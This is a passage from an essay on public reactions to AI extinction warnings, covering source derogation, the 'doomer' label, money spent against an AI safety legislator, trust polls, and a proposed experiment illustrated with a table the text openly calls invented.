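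The remark about psychosis is just an insult. Coxon's short time at Anthropic is a fair reason to doubt how much he knew about the company's plans, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and he had also worked at OpenAI.

Hamiel also gives reasons for disagreeing, so not all of this is source derogation, in which people lower their opinion of the speaker to escape the message. He says there is no evidence yet that AI can improve itself without limit, and that people who predict extinction seldom explain how it would happen. He had already dismissed such predictions as a "humble brag" in 2024, so Coxon's warning can't have created his hostility.

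Source derogation is more plausible among frightened readers. After Tenbarge shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, she received "a flood of messages from anxious folks" and from others who wondered why an industry would advertise its own deadliness. The idea that the warning is only marketing lets anxious readers stop worrying without judging any technical argument. If people accept it for that reason, they are controlling their fear, as Witte's model predicts. An experiment could test this by frightening only some participants, then offering everyone the marketing explanation. If the frightened group accepted it more readily, fear would be part of the reason people believe it.

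The label "doomer" works much as "eco-zealot" did for Just Stop Oil. Hamiel uses it for people who, in his view, seize on minuscule probabilities. But it also covers Hubinger, who thinks extinction is a serious risk, and Yudkowsky, who expects it if anyone builds superintelligence. It is applied to employees of AI companies and to people who want those companies closed. Once readers think of doomers as a group, they can dismiss a new speaker without finding out what the speaker believes or who pays them.

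### Opponents with money at stake

Some opposition to AI safety campaigners needs no psychological explanation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

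Investors who expect a law to cost them money have reason to fight its sponsor, and a softer warning would not have won them over. Campaigners are therefore wrong to conclude from investors' spending against the sponsor that the warning was too frightening.

The spending could still affect the public. Some voters who see many advertisements attacking a candidate will trust the candidate less, so polls might show trust falling after the candidate's warnings even if the warnings did not cause the fall. Just Stop Oil had a similar problem with hostile newspapers. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare voters who heard the warning before the advertisements began with voters who heard it afterwards, or randomly assign people to see the warning, the advertisements, both or neither.

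### Whether the public shares the hostility

In a September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have both shared that concern and distrusted the leaders, which is almost two-thirds of those concerned.

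So distrust of AI companies does not stop people from taking the danger seriously, and may be one reason they do, since someone who thinks their leaders are reckless has more reason to worry about what they are building. When the poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

The question behind the 74% figure covered only company leaders, not Hinton, Soares or Coxon. The figure also cannot show that warnings harmed the leaders' reputations, since people may distrust them over jobs, data centres or wealth. About a quarter of Americans in Politico's poll called the warnings a marketing stunt, so Serazio's suspicion is common but not the majority view.

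Experiments on AI warnings have produced almost no evidence about trust in independent speakers. A useful experiment would vary the speaker and the message separately. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to hear a company executive, a former employee or a university professor talk about either AI in medicine or the risk of extinction, then ask how much they trust the speaker, from 0 to 100. These results are invented:

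| Speaker | After a talk on medicine | After an extinction warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Former employee | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| University professor | 65 | 55 | −10 |

People already distrusted the executive before the warnings, but an ordinary poll taken afterwards would record only the middle column of scores, making it look as if warning of extinction had hurt the executive most. The professor would have lost the most trust by speaking out, but would still be the most trusted of the three.
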